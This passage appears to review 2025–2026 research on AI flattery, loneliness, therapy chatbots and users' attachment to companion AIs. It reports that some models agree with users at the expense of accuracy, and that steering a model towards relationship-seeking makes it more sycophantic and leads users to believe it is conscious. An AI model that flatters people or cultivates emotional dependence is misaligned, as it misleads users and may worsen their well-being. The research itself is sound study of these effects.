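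That choice doesn't show whether people want more flattery than they already get. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this by giving GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. They first asked each version factual questions and repeatedly pushed it towards a wrong answer. Then 200 people each talked to one version about three policy questions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

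| Instructions to the AI | Answers correct after pushback | Discussions in which opinion changed | Discussions in which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| None | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Agree, even at the expense of accuracy | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

The accurate version was the least popular. On a 5-point scale, people rated its respectfulness at 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version. They rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions, which they also trusted more. Neither of the deliberately flattering versions did significantly better than the version without instructions, which already flattered people a good deal.

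Opinions changed about equally often whichever version people talked to. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a change as small as the one Rathje and colleagues found. The accurate AI lowered people's confidence more often than the uninstructed one did. The evidence for differences among all four versions was weaker, and confidence also fell fairly often with the most flattering AI, which is hard to explain if flattery protects confidence. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a clearer trade-off. People had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their opinions than in other chatbots, but their opinions shifted more after talking to it.

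In a test of everyday writing, Naveed and Fain asked 198 other people to write two emails, one complaining that a shop had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and then revise them using the AI's feedback. People using the accurate AI added about 15 words to their drafts on average, while those using the gently supportive one added about 7. But the emails improved by similar amounts in all four groups. Both tasks were fairly easy, so the drafts may have had few problems for honest criticism to correct.

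Conlon and Schwardmann also found no demand for extra flattery. Their participants rated the more flattering AI as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. When the researchers sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance has not clearly grown since 2024. Companies may have settled near the level of flattery that most users like.

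People seem to object mainly to the accurate AI's disagreement rather than its tone, so a company may not be able to make an honest AI appealing just by making it friendlier. Naveed and Fain can't separate the effects of tone and disagreement because their instructions changed both. But Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in one of their experiments with imagined quarrels. A warm style made no clear difference to how highly people rated a reply's quality or how willing they were to return for more advice, while taking their side increased both. Those participants read only one reply about someone else's quarrel, so warmth might matter more over a long conversation.

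## Trials lasting weeks: loneliness and well-being

People usually feel better after a supportive chat with an AI, but a month of such chats may not leave them any better off. Suppose one conversation a day lifts a woman's mood by 0.2 standard deviations for two hours. Averaged over sixteen waking hours, the gain is 0.2 × 2/16 = 0.025 standard deviations, too little for even the largest trial to detect reliably. To improve her well-being over the month, the conversations would have to change something more lasting than her mood, such as how she sees her problems or how often she calls her friends.

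Trials lasting weeks mostly measure loneliness, life satisfaction or symptoms of depression. Loneliness is partly a belief about oneself. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, which several trials use in a long or short version, includes statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone". Someone could enjoy every conversation with a companion and still say she often feels this way. But these trials did not focus on how people interpret particular events, so they offer little evidence about appraisals such as "my sister doesn't care about me".

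### Compared with life as usual

In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI they liked for 28 days, while a comparison group carried on as usual. By the end, the daily conversations had left people lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they still found the conversations pleasant, and puts the number of participants in the trial at 12,365.

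In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), their plan for the trial, Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If the effect on loneliness were that small, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would be lonelier than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 52% of the time, instead of 50%. A real harm could therefore be too small for most people to notice. The planned analysis included everyone assigned the daily task, even those who skipped days, so the effect on people who kept it up may be larger. Fréget and colleagues expected a fifth of participants to drop out. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropping out had not depended on the group.

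The plan described two ways the conversations might do harm. Talking about personal matters every day might encourage rumination (going over a problem repeatedly without resolving it), and the AI might take the place of other people. The results are consistent with both. Fréget and colleagues also suspected that an AI that takes people's side in their conflicts could deepen their grievances. But they did not collect the conversations, so they can't check what the AIs told people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of deeper grievances after a single conversation about a conflict.

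The trial also can't separate the effects of the AI from those of the task. Someone who wrote about her worries on her own every evening for a month might also become gloomier and stay in more. Testing this would take a third group that reflected on the same topics without an AI.

Taking AI away seems to make people less lonely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. The two-week group also saw other people in person more often and felt better supported, but their time at work, mood and general well-being did not clearly change. Kirk and colleagues'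 UK trial and the three-week flattery trial found little effect on well-being either.

Emotional support probably explains little of this result. Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some participants who gave it up said they asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked an AI. Someone who takes all such questions to ChatGPT loses a few small reasons to talk to people, even if she doesn't see it as a friend.

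This trial has weaknesses too. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, although the result was similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. Because the trial accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, it probably missed those who depend on it most.

### Compared with a person or a puzzle

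A two-week trial with first-semester university students provides the most direct evidence that brief lifts in mood don't reduce loneliness over time. Ruo-Ning Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* reports on 296 students who each texted a chatbot, texted another student or wrote a brief daily journal entry. The researchers randomly paired the students who texted each other and told the chatbot, Sam, to act as a warm, attentive friend. Both texting groups averaged eight to ten messages a day.

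Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that students' negative mood fell just after they texted the chatbot Sam, as it did after they texted a person. But after two weeks, the students who texted Sam were no less lonely than at the start, and about as lonely as those who had written one sentence a day. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

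The researchers analysed the messages and found that Sam had expressed more empathy than the human partners had, so a lack of sympathy doesn't explain the result. But the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li told UBC News, the University of British Columbia's news site, that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Another student can also suggest lunch or a study group, and a third of those in the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

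The human pairs had the advantage of having met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The students were also not very lonely to begin with. With roughly 100 people per group, the margin of error on the comparison between Sam and the journal is about ±0.28 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a small benefit from Sam.

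A companion app did no better than word games. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing games such as Wordle. They checked screenshots to confirm that people did the task. About 15% dropped out, leaving 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the game group.

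The groups did not clearly differ in loneliness or in "social health", which was measured by a questionnaire about friendships, family relationships and belonging. After one week and after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, at about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 among the players. The difference had disappeared by the last day. Perhaps talking to Replika made people want company more for a while, or reminded them of what they were missing.

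The margin of error here is about ±0.32, so the result is consistent with either a modest benefit or a harm as small as those in the larger trials. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, to protect their privacy. This may have kept some from discussing the troubles a companion is supposed to help with.

They also measured how much of a mind people credited Replika with, such as an ability to feel or plan. People who credited it with more were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships and social lives, and by the last day the correlation was 0.71. But they did not score clearly higher or lower on the social health questionnaire. A user who sees Replika as humanlike may sincerely believe that it has improved her friendships, even if her answers about those friendships don't support this.

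Few people kept using Replika once the researchers stopped paying them to. In a survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it after the trial, compared with 62% of the word-game group who said they had kept playing.

### Compared with another topic

In two other trials, all participants talked to an AI, and the researchers varied the topic of conversation. This design comes closer to isolating the effect of discussing one's troubles.

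In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even when the problem was very severe, 62% followed it, and people were about as willing to act on advice with serious consequences as on trivial suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the conversation contained flattery, but a broader measure of sycophancy did not predict whether they followed it.

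Following advice about a problem brought no extra benefit over talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. At the second survey they scored 0.02 lower, with a margin of error from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Such measures usually have a standard deviation near 1, so a lasting advantage of even d = 0.2 is very unlikely.

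People who said they had followed the advice felt better than people who hadn't, and this was equally true when the advice was about a hobby. The advice itself may not be the cause, since people who are ready to make changes in their lives may both act on suggestions and feel better for other reasons.

People whose AI was given their personal details were slightly more likely to follow its advice than people whose AI had none (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Their well-being at the second survey was also slightly higher, but no higher than in the hobby group.

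Luettgau and colleagues caution that they tested one brief conversation, with one model in one country, and that most people brought fairly minor problems. They also used an extra filter, which ordinary users don't have, to block harmful advice. Since the hobby group also talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that tested both topic and voice. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the final sample had 981 people. Some typed, some spoke to a version with a neutral voice, and others spoke to a more expressive one. Separately, the researchers assigned people to discuss personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, to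 discuss impersonal ones, such as how history shaped modern technology, or to choose their own.

| Outcome after four weeks | Neutral voice vs typing | Expressive voice vs typing | Personal topics vs free choice | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

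"Problematic use" means compulsive use that causes problems in the rest of a person's life. The voice and topic columns compare groups that Fang and colleagues formed at random. The time-per-day column shows only a correlation, and its figures are slopes, so their sizes can't be compared with those in the other columns.

The differences between the randomised groups are tiny. A gap of 0.04 on the loneliness scale is about 0.05 standard deviations. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on ChatGPT, so talking about personal matters doesn't seem to create dependence by itself.

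Even these differences may not be due only to voice and topic, because Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent equal time with ChatGPT. People using the expressive voice averaged about six minutes a day, while people who typed averaged just over four. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most typists, and keen users tended to be lonelier, so matching people on time could make typing look worse than it is.

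Typed replies were also the most empathetic. An AI classifier used by Fang and colleagues found empathy in 47% of typed replies, 43% of those in the expressive voice and 29% of those in the neutral voice. Yet, as with Sam, people who got the most empathetic replies were not less lonely at the end.

Over the month, loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and people also spent a little less time with others. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

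### Are heavy users lonelier because of the AI?

In the best-known result from Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, even after accounting for their starting levels on these measures. Average daily use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He might start talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night and also end the month lonelier, even if the conversations helped. Adjusting for how lonely he was on the first day wouldn't correct for this. The same problem affects the finding that the advantages of voice faded among heavy users.

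In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell when people gave up AI, but it did not clearly fall more for those who had used it more each day. This is partial evidence against the idea that more minutes a day make people lonelier, because the heaviest users should then have benefited most. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had built more of their routine around it. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't show whether light users would have gained less.

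### Chatbots built for therapy

Trials of therapy chatbots report better results. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 12-week trial by Anat Shoshani and colleagues of 995 Israeli students in mild to moderate distress. About a third used a chatbot called Kai, a third attended weekly group therapy with psychologists, and a third stayed on a waiting list.

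Anxiety fell more with Kai than in either of the other groups, and depression fell more than on the waiting list. Well-being and life satisfaction also rose more with Kai than in either of the other groups, and these gains were still present three months later. Kai made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress. According to De Freitas, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion in a six-week study improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who had not received the app.

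Kai sets exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts, and adds journaling, mindfulness and daily check-ins. It can bring in a human in an emergency. In Rimé's terms, Kai gives people cognitive help as well as comfort. The breakup chatbot by Menzel and colleagues was similar in this respect, and it also reduced distress.

The goals also differed, since Kai's users were working on symptoms that bothered them, whereas the people in Fang's trial only had to talk for five minutes. Shoshani and colleagues also recruited students who were already distressed and so had more room to improve. The students on the waiting list were equally distressed at the start, so this does not account for the result, but it could explain why Kai had a measurable benefit when a chatbot for the general public might not.

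One reason for caution is that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. All the outcomes are also self-reported, and many participants had stopped responding by the three-month survey. Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so it was a weak treatment for the chatbot to beat. The study took place during a period of national stress in Israel, which Shoshani says probably affected the results.

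Shoshani attributes some of the benefit for anxiety to Kai being available at any hour. If that were the main reason, an ordinary supportive chatbot might do just as well. The students who texted Sam got no lasting benefit, but they were less troubled to begin with. Researchers could test this directly by giving distressed people either Kai or a chatbot that only listens and comforts. They should also ask participants about their thoughts, because the symptom questionnaires can't show whether a change in beliefs made people feel better.

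Kai's users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. Some may have felt well enough not to need it, while others may have settled for the chatbot when a therapist would have helped them more.

### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison.

| Trial | AI group | Comparison group | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
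| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversation | Life as usual | Lonelier, less satisfied with life |
| Zhao and colleagues | Usual AI use after one day off | Two weeks without AI | Lonelier |
| Li | Texting a supportive chatbot | Texting another student | Lonelier |
| Li | Texting a supportive chatbot | One-sentence journal | No clear difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatting with Replika | Word games | No clear difference |
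| Fang and colleagues | Personal topics with ChatGPT | Free choice of topic with ChatGPT | Slightly lonelier |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice from GPT-4o on a problem | Talking to GPT-4o about a hobby | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Therapy chatbot | Waiting list | Less anxious and depressed |

None of the trials of general-purpose or companion AI found a lasting benefit. Whether they found harm or no difference may depend largely on their size. If talking to an AI every day raises loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations, a trial with thousands of people will detect it, but one with 80 people per group will usually find no clear difference. So the null result for Replika doesn't contradict the French trial's result.

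Most participants were also following instructions to use the AI. Someone who has to chat every day may have nothing to discuss and search for a worry to bring up, unlike a person who opens an app because she is upset. Shi and colleagues found that people rated AI support above a stranger's only if they had wanted an AI. In Fang's trial, people averaged 5.3 minutes a day when the minimum was five, which suggests that many stopped soon after meeting the requirement. Both the benefits and the dependence could be larger than these trials suggest when people choose to use a companion.

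Zhao and colleagues studied people who had chosen to use AI, but those people mostly used it for work. Surveys of companion users cover people who chose AI for support, but they don't randomly assign anyone to use it.

Participants are also rarely very lonely. In Fang's trial, average loneliness at the start was 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. In the French pilot, the median was 5 on a scale from 3 to 9, roughly the score of someone who feels left out and lacks company some of the time but hardly ever feels isolated. People like this have less to gain from a companion than a housebound widower does, and more time with friends that it could displace.

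There is little good evidence about people in his position. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. But loneliness might have fallen anyway, as it did among the people without a chatbot in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. A trial could recruit very lonely people who want an AI companion and give half of them access a few months before the rest. Those who wait would show how much loneliness falls without one, although some of them might download another app.

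## Trials of attachment: wanting the AI more while enjoying it less

People might lose interest in daily conversations with an AI if the conversations bring no lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues tested whether they do, and whether an AI that acts like a friend is harder to give up. They tracked liking and wanting separately because the two can differ. For example, a gambler may still feel a strong urge to play long after he has stopped enjoying it.

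### An AI with adjustable friendliness

A language model processes a message in layers, each of which turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them on to the next. Kirk and colleagues had three language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship with the user, and the other avoided one. From these pairs they calculated a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that shifts the model towards the friendlier kind of reply when added at one of its layers, and towards the colder kind when subtracted:

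new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The trial used five values of the multiplier λ, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warmest and most personal) in steps of 0.5. At 0, the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as its developer had released it. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the model's friendliness rose steadily with λ, and its replies stayed coherent.

Researchers usually instruct a model to be friendly, but users can override that instruction. When simulated users asked the models to act less like a friend, the instructed models' friendliness fell by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model's barely changed.

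The friendlier settings are close to the models people already use. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on the same kind of scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.3.

Steering also changed how much the model flattered people. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The friendly versions in the trial were therefore probably more flattering too, so we can't tell from the results how much of people's attachment came from the AI's displays of feeling and how much from its agreeing with them.

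### What changed over the month

The main trial enrolled 2,026 UK adults, who talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or debated British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. About 90% stayed to the end.

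A second study gave 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool a single session and questioned them again a month later. It used the same settings and topics, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. People willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may differ from people who sign up for one session, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

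The table compares the two friendly settings in the month-long trial with the two cold ones.

| Outcome (points out of 100, unless noted) | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 |
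| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.9 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | −0.02, not clear |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.05, not clear |
| Seeing the AI as more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 |

The friendly versions' advantage in appeal shrank by 62%, but only about half of that was because people tired of them. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more. People liked the +0.5 setting best. The +1 setting put some of them off, perhaps because they found so much feeling from a machine unconvincing.

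Companies train their models on ratings that usually compare replies from a single conversation, when a friendly AI has its greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will like the same behaviour after a month.

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster among people with a friendlier AI. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was also faster among those with a friendlier AI.

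Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI for good. This looks more like sadness about something pleasant ending than a craving that builds up gradually. Some people may also have been sorry to see a paid study end, since 93% said they had enjoyed it. But everyone was leaving the same study, so this doesn't explain why people with a friendly AI were sadder than people with a cold one.

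Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behaviour. After the last survey, they told participants they were about to shut down the servers and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI, for no extra pay. In the month-long trial 44% did so, compared with 28% in the single-session study. Goodbyes were most common at the +0.5 setting, but they were not clearly more common across the friendly settings as a whole than across the cold ones. Many people with the coldest AI also said goodbye, perhaps because they were curious about how it would respond. Almost 16% of them felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings.

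People with a friendly AI said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. People who had discussed emotional topics also said this, scoring 7.4 points higher than those who had debated policy. Neither effect appeared a month after a single session. People don't always act on such intentions. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, more people kept playing word games afterwards than kept talking to Replika.

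### Mood, well-being and beliefs about AI

People felt better after talking to a friendly AI than after a cold one, by 2.9 points on average. This advantage shrank over the month but probably did not disappear. If the trends Kirk and colleagues report were steady, it fell from about 3.7 points at the start to about 2.1 at the end.

The better moods did not come with better emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues measured each with a score that combined standard questionnaires. The emotional health score mainly covers depression, anxiety and well-being, and the social health score covers loneliness and social contact. The friendly AI made no clear difference to either score, and the margins of error rule out a benefit as large as d = 0.2.

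People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations did no direct harm and only took the place of something better. Compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters had improved by 0.16 standard deviations, while the emotional group had not changed. But this comparison is between two studies, and if people who sign up for a month of daily tasks tend to improve a little anyway, the emotional conversations may have done slight harm. Either way, discussing their troubles with the AI every day gave people no lasting emotional benefit.

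Beliefs about the AI itself did change. On average, participants still saw it as more a tool than a friend, but those with a friendly version placed it 14.5 points closer to "friend". This effect, one of the largest in the trial, appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same.

At the end of the month, people with a friendly AI were more likely to say that AI seems conscious when they talk to it, and that it really is conscious. Both beliefs were about AI in general, not just the version they had used. The measure of the second belief combined five questions, including whether AI has emotions and whether insults hurt it. Most people remained sceptical. In the single-session study, the AI's friendliness made no difference to these beliefs a month later, so one conversation was apparently not enough to change them.

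Kirk and colleagues did not ask about consciousness at the start, so the 4.9-point difference could come from friendly versions raising the belief or cold versions lowering it. It was probably both, because the belief rose in roughly a straight line across the five settings, with about half of the difference on each side of the ordinary model. Switching from the ordinary model to a friendlier one might therefore raise a user's belief by only two or three points.

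The AI could influence this belief without arguing for it, because a system that claims to have feelings and memories gives its user apparent evidence that it does. People also thought the friendlier versions remembered more about them, even when the AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

### Who wanted it more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant, because averages could hide people who were developing problems. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting by sadness at parting from it.

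| Trend over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 44.8% |
| Liking fell, wanting rose | 23.4% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 19.1% |
| Liking rose, wanting fell | 12.7% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the 23.4% as showing signs of a developing dependency, which does not mean that almost a quarter of people became dependent. The grouping depends only on whether each trend pointed up or down, so someone whose enjoyment slipped from 71 to 70 while her sadness rose from 20 to 21 would count. It also leaves out well-being, so some of these people may have benefited from the conversations.

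The share of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell, 23.4%, is also lower than it would be if the two trends were independent. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%, so about 29% (0.682 × 0.425) would then show both. Liking and wanting therefore still tended to move together, and the 23.4% alone is not evidence that an AI makes them diverge.

The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly AI, the combination most like real companionship, with people who debated policy subjects, such as the health service, with a cold one. For every 12 people in each group, about one more in the first group came to want the AI more while enjoying it less. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.63, that difference implies that roughly 26% of the first group and 18% of the second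 showed this pattern. Companionship therefore seems to raise the risk, but nearly a fifth of people showed the pattern after a month of debating policy with a cold AI.

Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting the AI, since people can be sad to finish a good novel without wanting to start it again. Still, people who felt sadder at parting from the AI also expected to seek more AI companionship in future, and this link was stronger among those who had used a friendly AI.

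Compared with people who had rarely or never used AI, heavy users were 11.4 points sadder at parting and 19.9 points more likely to expect to seek AI companionship. People with poorer social health found the AI less engaging than others but were more interested in using one for company later. Both groups reacted about as strongly to the cold AI and the policy debates as to the companion-like combination, so they seem more responsive to AI in general.

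### How one conversation affects the next choice

People in the UK trial could not choose their AI or decide whether to have one. Shi and colleagues studied that choice and found that people rate an AI's support above a stranger's only if they had wanted an AI. But a conversation can influence their next choice even if they had wanted something else.

Those who preferred an AI expected a stranger to be much more judgemental than an AI (d = 1.17) and only slightly more supportive (d = 0.06). Those who preferred a person expected about the same amount of judgement from both, but much more support from the person (d = 1.40).

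Shi and colleagues then assigned partners at random. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got an AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a human. Similarly, among people who had wanted an AI, those who got a human were more likely to choose a human next time. They call this *path dependence*, meaning that earlier experiences or choices influence later ones.

Path dependence might keep people with an AI because they never learn how good talking to a person can be. Participants found the strangers far less judgemental than they had expected. A man who always takes his worries to ChatGPT for fear of being judged will not discover this. But the same results suggest that a good conversation with a person can lead someone to choose people again.

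Participants chose again immediately after one chat. To see whether preferences change over a longer period, Shi and colleagues used Fang and colleagues' 28-day ChatGPT trial, with the same 981 people. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would with a human. They could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
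|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The impersonal group also used ChatGPT every day, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the change. Even in the personal group, far more people would choose a human than an AI.

The groups were not well matched. Before the trial, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. With over 300 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the final sample, and different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group, which could explain the difference. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, but a group that liked AI more at the start might also have been more likely to grow fond of it.

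Participants whose ChatGPT validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end of the trial. The same was true of those who shared more problems and sought more support. Someone who confides more will receive more validation, so the correlation doesn't show that validation changed anyone's preference.

Preferring AI is also different from depending on it. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics ended the month slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who chose their own topics, though both groups became more willing to take personal matters to an AI.

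### Stumbling into support

People may form this preference without looking for a companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare the process to a friendship forming at work. Two coworkers collaborate on a task, one mentions something personal, the other responds warmly, and their relationship changes. Similarly, someone who asks an AI for help with a tense email may start complaining about the coworker it is for. If the reply is kind, she may return with other troubles.

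They argue that an AI attracts people more strongly than a new confidant at work does, because friends are sometimes asleep, busy or distracted. Each easy conversation makes calling a friend seem like more effort. Ibrahim and colleagues found a hint of this effect. People who had talked to a flattering AI expected that getting someone close to them to understand the same problem would take more effort.

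The free-choice group in the 28-day trial provides some evidence for this. Only about 10% of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, but their preference for AI rose by nearly as much. A little personal conversation, mixed in with other uses, may be enough to increase that preference.

The evidence about how people start using AI for emotional support is weaker. It comes mainly from an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. Because everyone in that community had ended up with a strong interest in AI companionship, the analysis can't show how many people complain to ChatGPT about a colleague once and never do it again.

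Shi and colleagues propose that an AI should tell users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support. A notice would make the change visible, but it may not do much to change what users do next. When Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues warned people that an AI might flatter them, the people trusted it less but were influenced almost as much.

### Attachment without symptoms of addiction

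In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and elsewhere, asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. The suggested activities included discussing stress at work and trying to build a friendship with the AI. A comparison group of 60 people used the internet and AI as usual. The study took place in the summer of 2024, so the systems were older than those in most recent trials.

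| Change over five weeks | Emotional use | Normal use | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to AI | +61% | +28% | +33 |
| Seeing AI as empathetic | +35% | +9% | +26 |
| Satisfaction with AI | +18% | +7% | +11 |
| Dependence on AI | +9% | +10% | −1, not clear |

The attachment figure sounds more dramatic than it is because it comes from one question with a 5-point scale, on which a move from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% rise. Given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from 2 to 64 percentage points. On average, people in the emotional-use group still slightly disagreed that they felt attached, although 40% agreed by the end. One participant cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT, which they felt knew them better than their close friends did.

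The dependence questionnaire asked about symptoms such as excessive use, loss of control and withdrawal. About 15% of each group had at least one symptom at the end, and the two groups had changed by similar amounts. The margin of error on the difference is about ±11 percentage points, so a small rise in dependence could have gone unnoticed.

In this study, satisfaction rose along with attachment, unlike in the UK trial. The difference may be because most of these participants had rarely used AI and were still discovering what it could do. Some had expected it to have no emotional intelligence.

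People in the emotional-use group also became more comfortable discussing stress, health and social difficulties with an AI than people who used AI normally, but they did not become more comfortable seeking companionship from it. They seem to have become attached to the AI while still regarding it mainly as a source of help.

### Is it addiction?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review team, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, found that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

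In psychology, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, draws confidence from them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Addiction requires losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing it despite harm, so using a chatbot for comfort isn't an addiction by itself.

By these definitions, the UK trial measured some parts of attachment, including sadness at parting and the wish to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, but not whether the AI gave people the confidence to do other things. It did not test for addiction, because the researchers set the schedule and participants had no chance to lose control of their use. The Microsoft study included questions about loss of control and withdrawal, and found no clear effect.

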